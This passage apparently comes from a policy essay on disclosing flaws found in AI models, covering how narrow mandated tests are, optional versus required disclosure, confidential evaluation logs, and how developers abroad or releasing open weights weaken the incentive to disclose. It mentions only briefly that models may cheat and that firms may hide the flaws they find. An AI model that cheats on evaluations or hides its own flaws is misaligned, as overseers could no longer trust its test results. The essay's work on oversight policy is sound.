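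Regulators can require only the tests they think of. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A required AI test could be just as narrow, and a developer running it could also make little effort to bring out the bad behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates tests of uneven validity with little outside input. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

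The best disclosure rule may depend on how much companies already know. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) models a company that can investigate the social and environmental harm its supplier causes. If the company doesn't know its supplier's impact, the market learns most when the company can investigate unobserved and choose whether to publish. If it already knows, visible investigation and compulsory disclosure work better.

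Regulators could require public tests for cheating and other failures that developers already know how to measure, and give exploratory research more freedom. To stop developers from using that freedom to hide what they find, Ding suggests pairing voluntary public warnings with mandatory evaluation logs, which an oversight body or outside evaluator would keep confidential.

### Developers outside the rules

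A rule rarely covers every company with the flaw. Some developers are abroad, and some publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run a copy.

Suppose A and B must follow the combined reforms, while a third developer, C, has the same flaw but doesn't have to disclose it. Under the reforms, A loses 10 by disclosing and expects to lose 12 by staying silent. If disclosure also sends customers worth 3 to C, A's loss from disclosing rises to 13 and silence is stable again. The reforms can fail even if C's advantage is fairly small.

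The levers differ in whether they can reach C:

| Lever | Does it work on a developer outside the rules? |
|---|---|
| Exposure by outside testers | Yes, if they can use or download the model |
| Equal naming of all affected models | Yes, on the same condition |
| Cover-up penalty and leniency | Only if the developer has sales or assets the authority can reach |
| Reward or escrow | Only if the developer chooses to take part |
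| Required tests | Only where buyers or market access depend on them |

If testers checked every available model, including C's, and named all the affected ones together, C would lose much of its advantage. They wouldn't need C's cooperation or proof of what C knew. Testers can examine a model more thoroughly when its weights are open than when they can reach it only through a company's website, and the developer of an open-weight model can't later withdraw the evidence.

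Open models can also help researchers find flaws in closed ones. If a researcher finds a failure in a downloaded model that a common training method could explain, the obvious next step is to test the closed models for it. C's existence would therefore raise A and B's risk of exposure, which counteracts their incentive to conceal the failure for fear of losing customers to C.

The EU's AI Act can penalize developers anywhere that put models on the European market, but a fine would do little to deter a developer with no European revenue. Escrows and rewards work only if developers trust the intermediary, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to disclose a dangerous flaw to one that answered to the American government. An independent body with members from several countries might have a better chance of earning that trust.

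Repair is harder because the developer of an open model can't update copies that others have already downloaded. An embargo that lasts until every copy is safe would never end, so a coordinator would have to announce the flaw on a fixed date and withhold only the working attack.

Large buyers can bring some outside developers under the testing rules. A government or bank could refuse to use any model that lacks published test results, whether it pays for the model or downloads it for free. That would give C a reason to take the tests, but it would not affect someone who runs a flawed copy at home.
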